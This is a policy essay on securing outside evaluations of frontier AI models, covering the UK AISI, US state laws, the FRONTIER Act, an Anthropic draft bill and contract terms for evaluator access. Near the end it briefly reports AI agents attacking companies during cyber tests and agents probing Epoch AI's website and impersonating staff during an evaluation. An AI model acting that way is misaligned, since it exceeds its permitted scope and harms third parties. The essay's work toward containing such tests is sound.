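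In the UK, AISI can't compel a company to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this arrangement proved in September, when the White House reportedly asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, which is long enough for an institute that tests models in the last weeks before release to miss one entirely.

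California, New York and Illinois have laws on the safety of frontier models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but sets no security standard for the outsiders who test their models. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Illinois law differs from the others mainly in its independent audits.

Congress has a more detailed proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, as Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would create two kinds of outside review:

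| | Annual audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years |
| Main question | Has the company followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Much the same, whenever the verifier asks |
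| Security rules the developer may impose | Limits on notes and copies, review on its premises, confidentiality | Reasonable rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |

Under the text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a verifier must also describe any material limit on its scope, access or information. The report goes to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer could still use security as an excuse, but its regulator would see the verifier's account of the limits. The US Attorney General, or state attorneys general who had opted in, could seek fines of up to $1 million a day for a violation. This is a stronger check than the EU Code's undefined promise. But the access clauses don't mention weights or activations, so the developer and verifier could still disagree about whether white-box access is "reasonably necessary".

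The bill does less to secure the evaluators. It refers to confidentiality requirements for verifiers and extends them to subcontractors, a sensible precaution after the breaches at Mercor and Braintrust. It leaves most of the detail to later rules for licensing verifiers, which could include a minimum security standard. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

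Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Unauthorised access to weights would count, but the Mythos incident probably wouldn't have, because the group reportedly used the model without reaching its weights. The theft of an evaluator's key to an unreleased model might therefore go unreported unless it led to serious harm.

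The main rival is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

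The draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' qualifications. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Security would be an obvious place for such auditors to save money. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on AI companies' own security.

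*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates criticized it. The promised changes mainly concern how far the bill would override state laws. Both bills would override some of those laws, so a weak federal standard for evaluators could prevent states from setting a stronger one.

### Terms for each stage of access

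Until such laws take effect, security duties mostly come from contracts. Hurel and colleagues list controls that developers and evaluators could write into their contracts. The table below puts the main ones in the order they would apply.

| Stage | Developer's duties | Shared duties |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Set tiers of access according to clearance or the scope of the test | Vet the evaluator, screen its staff and assess its security |
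| Setting limits | Approve access by need, provide narrow API endpoints and apply least privilege | Limit access to the evaluation and ban logging that could serve distillation |
| During the test | Look for suspicious patterns in queries and provide environments that block exports | Log and review sessions, watch for anomalies and train staff |
| After a breach or dangerous finding | None listed | Notify the other side and coordinate disclosure |
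| End date | Make credentials expire automatically | Follow a termination checklist and look for dormant accounts |
| After the test | None listed | Destroy data as the contract requires |

The original table has 21 groups of controls, with eight assigned to the developer, 13 to both sides and none to the evaluator alone. It has no row for model manipulation, although the same paper rates write access to a model's internals as the riskiest kind. A contract that allows fine-tuning would need extra terms, such as a ban on overwriting the original model and a date for deleting the modified version.

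When two parties share a duty, each may expect the other to carry it out. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular for leaving machines that ran Claude open to the internet. A contract could prevent this by naming one person to check that the machines are isolated before each test and another to confirm that check.

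Vetting catches only the weaknesses someone thinks to look for. METR's stolen key was on a researcher's personal server, which a review of METR's official systems might have missed. Irregular would probably have passed a general security assessment, since security is its business. An assessment would be more useful if it covered the particular test, including every machine that will hold a key.

**Limits on scope** can interfere with good science if they are badly worded. The ban on "distillation-style" logging is meant to stop an evaluator from collecting training data for a rival model, but a careful evaluator also keeps every prompt and reply so that others can check its work. The contract could allow complete logs but ban their use for training and specify where the evaluator stores them. Hurel and colleagues also list intellectual property non-compete clauses. If these are too broad,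 they could stop an evaluator from working with several developers, which it needs to do to compare their models.

Session logging helps both sides reconstruct a theft, but it can expose the evaluator's secret questions. The contract should therefore specify who can read the logs and when. For instance, the developer could see the number and timing of requests during the test, but read their content only if an alarm goes off.

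**Breach notice** needs a deadline in hours. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If its contract gave the evaluator another 72 hours to tell the developer about a theft of weights, the government might not hear about it until six days after the evaluator discovered it. A 24-hour limit in the contract would cut this to four days. A deadline can't help while a theft remains undetected, as one at METR did for much of three weeks.

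Irregular's incidents also show that notifying clients does not amount to public disclosure. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular traced breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to one issue and told all four companies in late July. The companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. In early August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected.

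An evaluator with several clients may owe each of them confidentiality, which makes a joint announcement difficult. Contracts could let the evaluator publish the technical cause of an incident after a fixed period without naming the clients. Hurel and colleagues also suggest protecting good-faith researchers from liability. Without such protection, an evaluator that made a mistake might wait for legal advice before warning anyone.

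**End dates** work best when credentials expire automatically, because nobody has to remember to cancel them. But some investigations overrun for good reasons, as METR and Redwood Research's visit to OpenAI did. A contract should include a quick way to extend access, or evaluators will ask at the start for longer access than they need.

**Deletion** protects raw reasoning and dangerous outputs from later theft, but it can also destroy the evidence behind a published result. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to keep the unredacted report of an annual audit while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Relying on the developer alone to keep the underlying records would be risky, because the developer might later dispute the findings. The evaluator could delete its transcripts but keep a hash of them to verify the developer's copies, though this wouldn't help if the developer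 had lost those copies.

### Reviews since the July incidents

In August 2026, after the incidents at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI promised to review its outside testing "in the coming weeks". It said it would examine how it identifies higher-risk tests, agrees on their scope, and decides whether to allow internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test, and clarify how evaluators report incidents.

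The review covers keeping AI agents off the internet and deciding when to stop a test, both of which are missing from RUSI's May table. The RUSI paper mostly treats the evaluator, or someone who has hacked it, as the threat. After July, a contract also has to cover what happens if the model itself attacks someone, including who can stop the test at night and who pays for the damage.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of its review, and Irregular does not appear to have published the guide to safe cyber evaluations that OpenAI said it was preparing. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), an article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports that critics dismissed Irregular's account of the damage as "marketing spin". In September, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed a June 2026 brief on security for AI agents, but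 its latest report on third-party assessments dated from August 2025.

Governments have published more. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its incident and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had by then made the changes it promised to internet access, monitoring and test design. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, and a small non-profit might struggle to get that kind of support.

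In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, a guide for organisations that test AI models' hacking abilities. It recommends practising emergency shutdowns and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards to contain a model. Developers could write these recommendations into their contracts without waiting for a new law.

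Such terms were still needed after July. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data.
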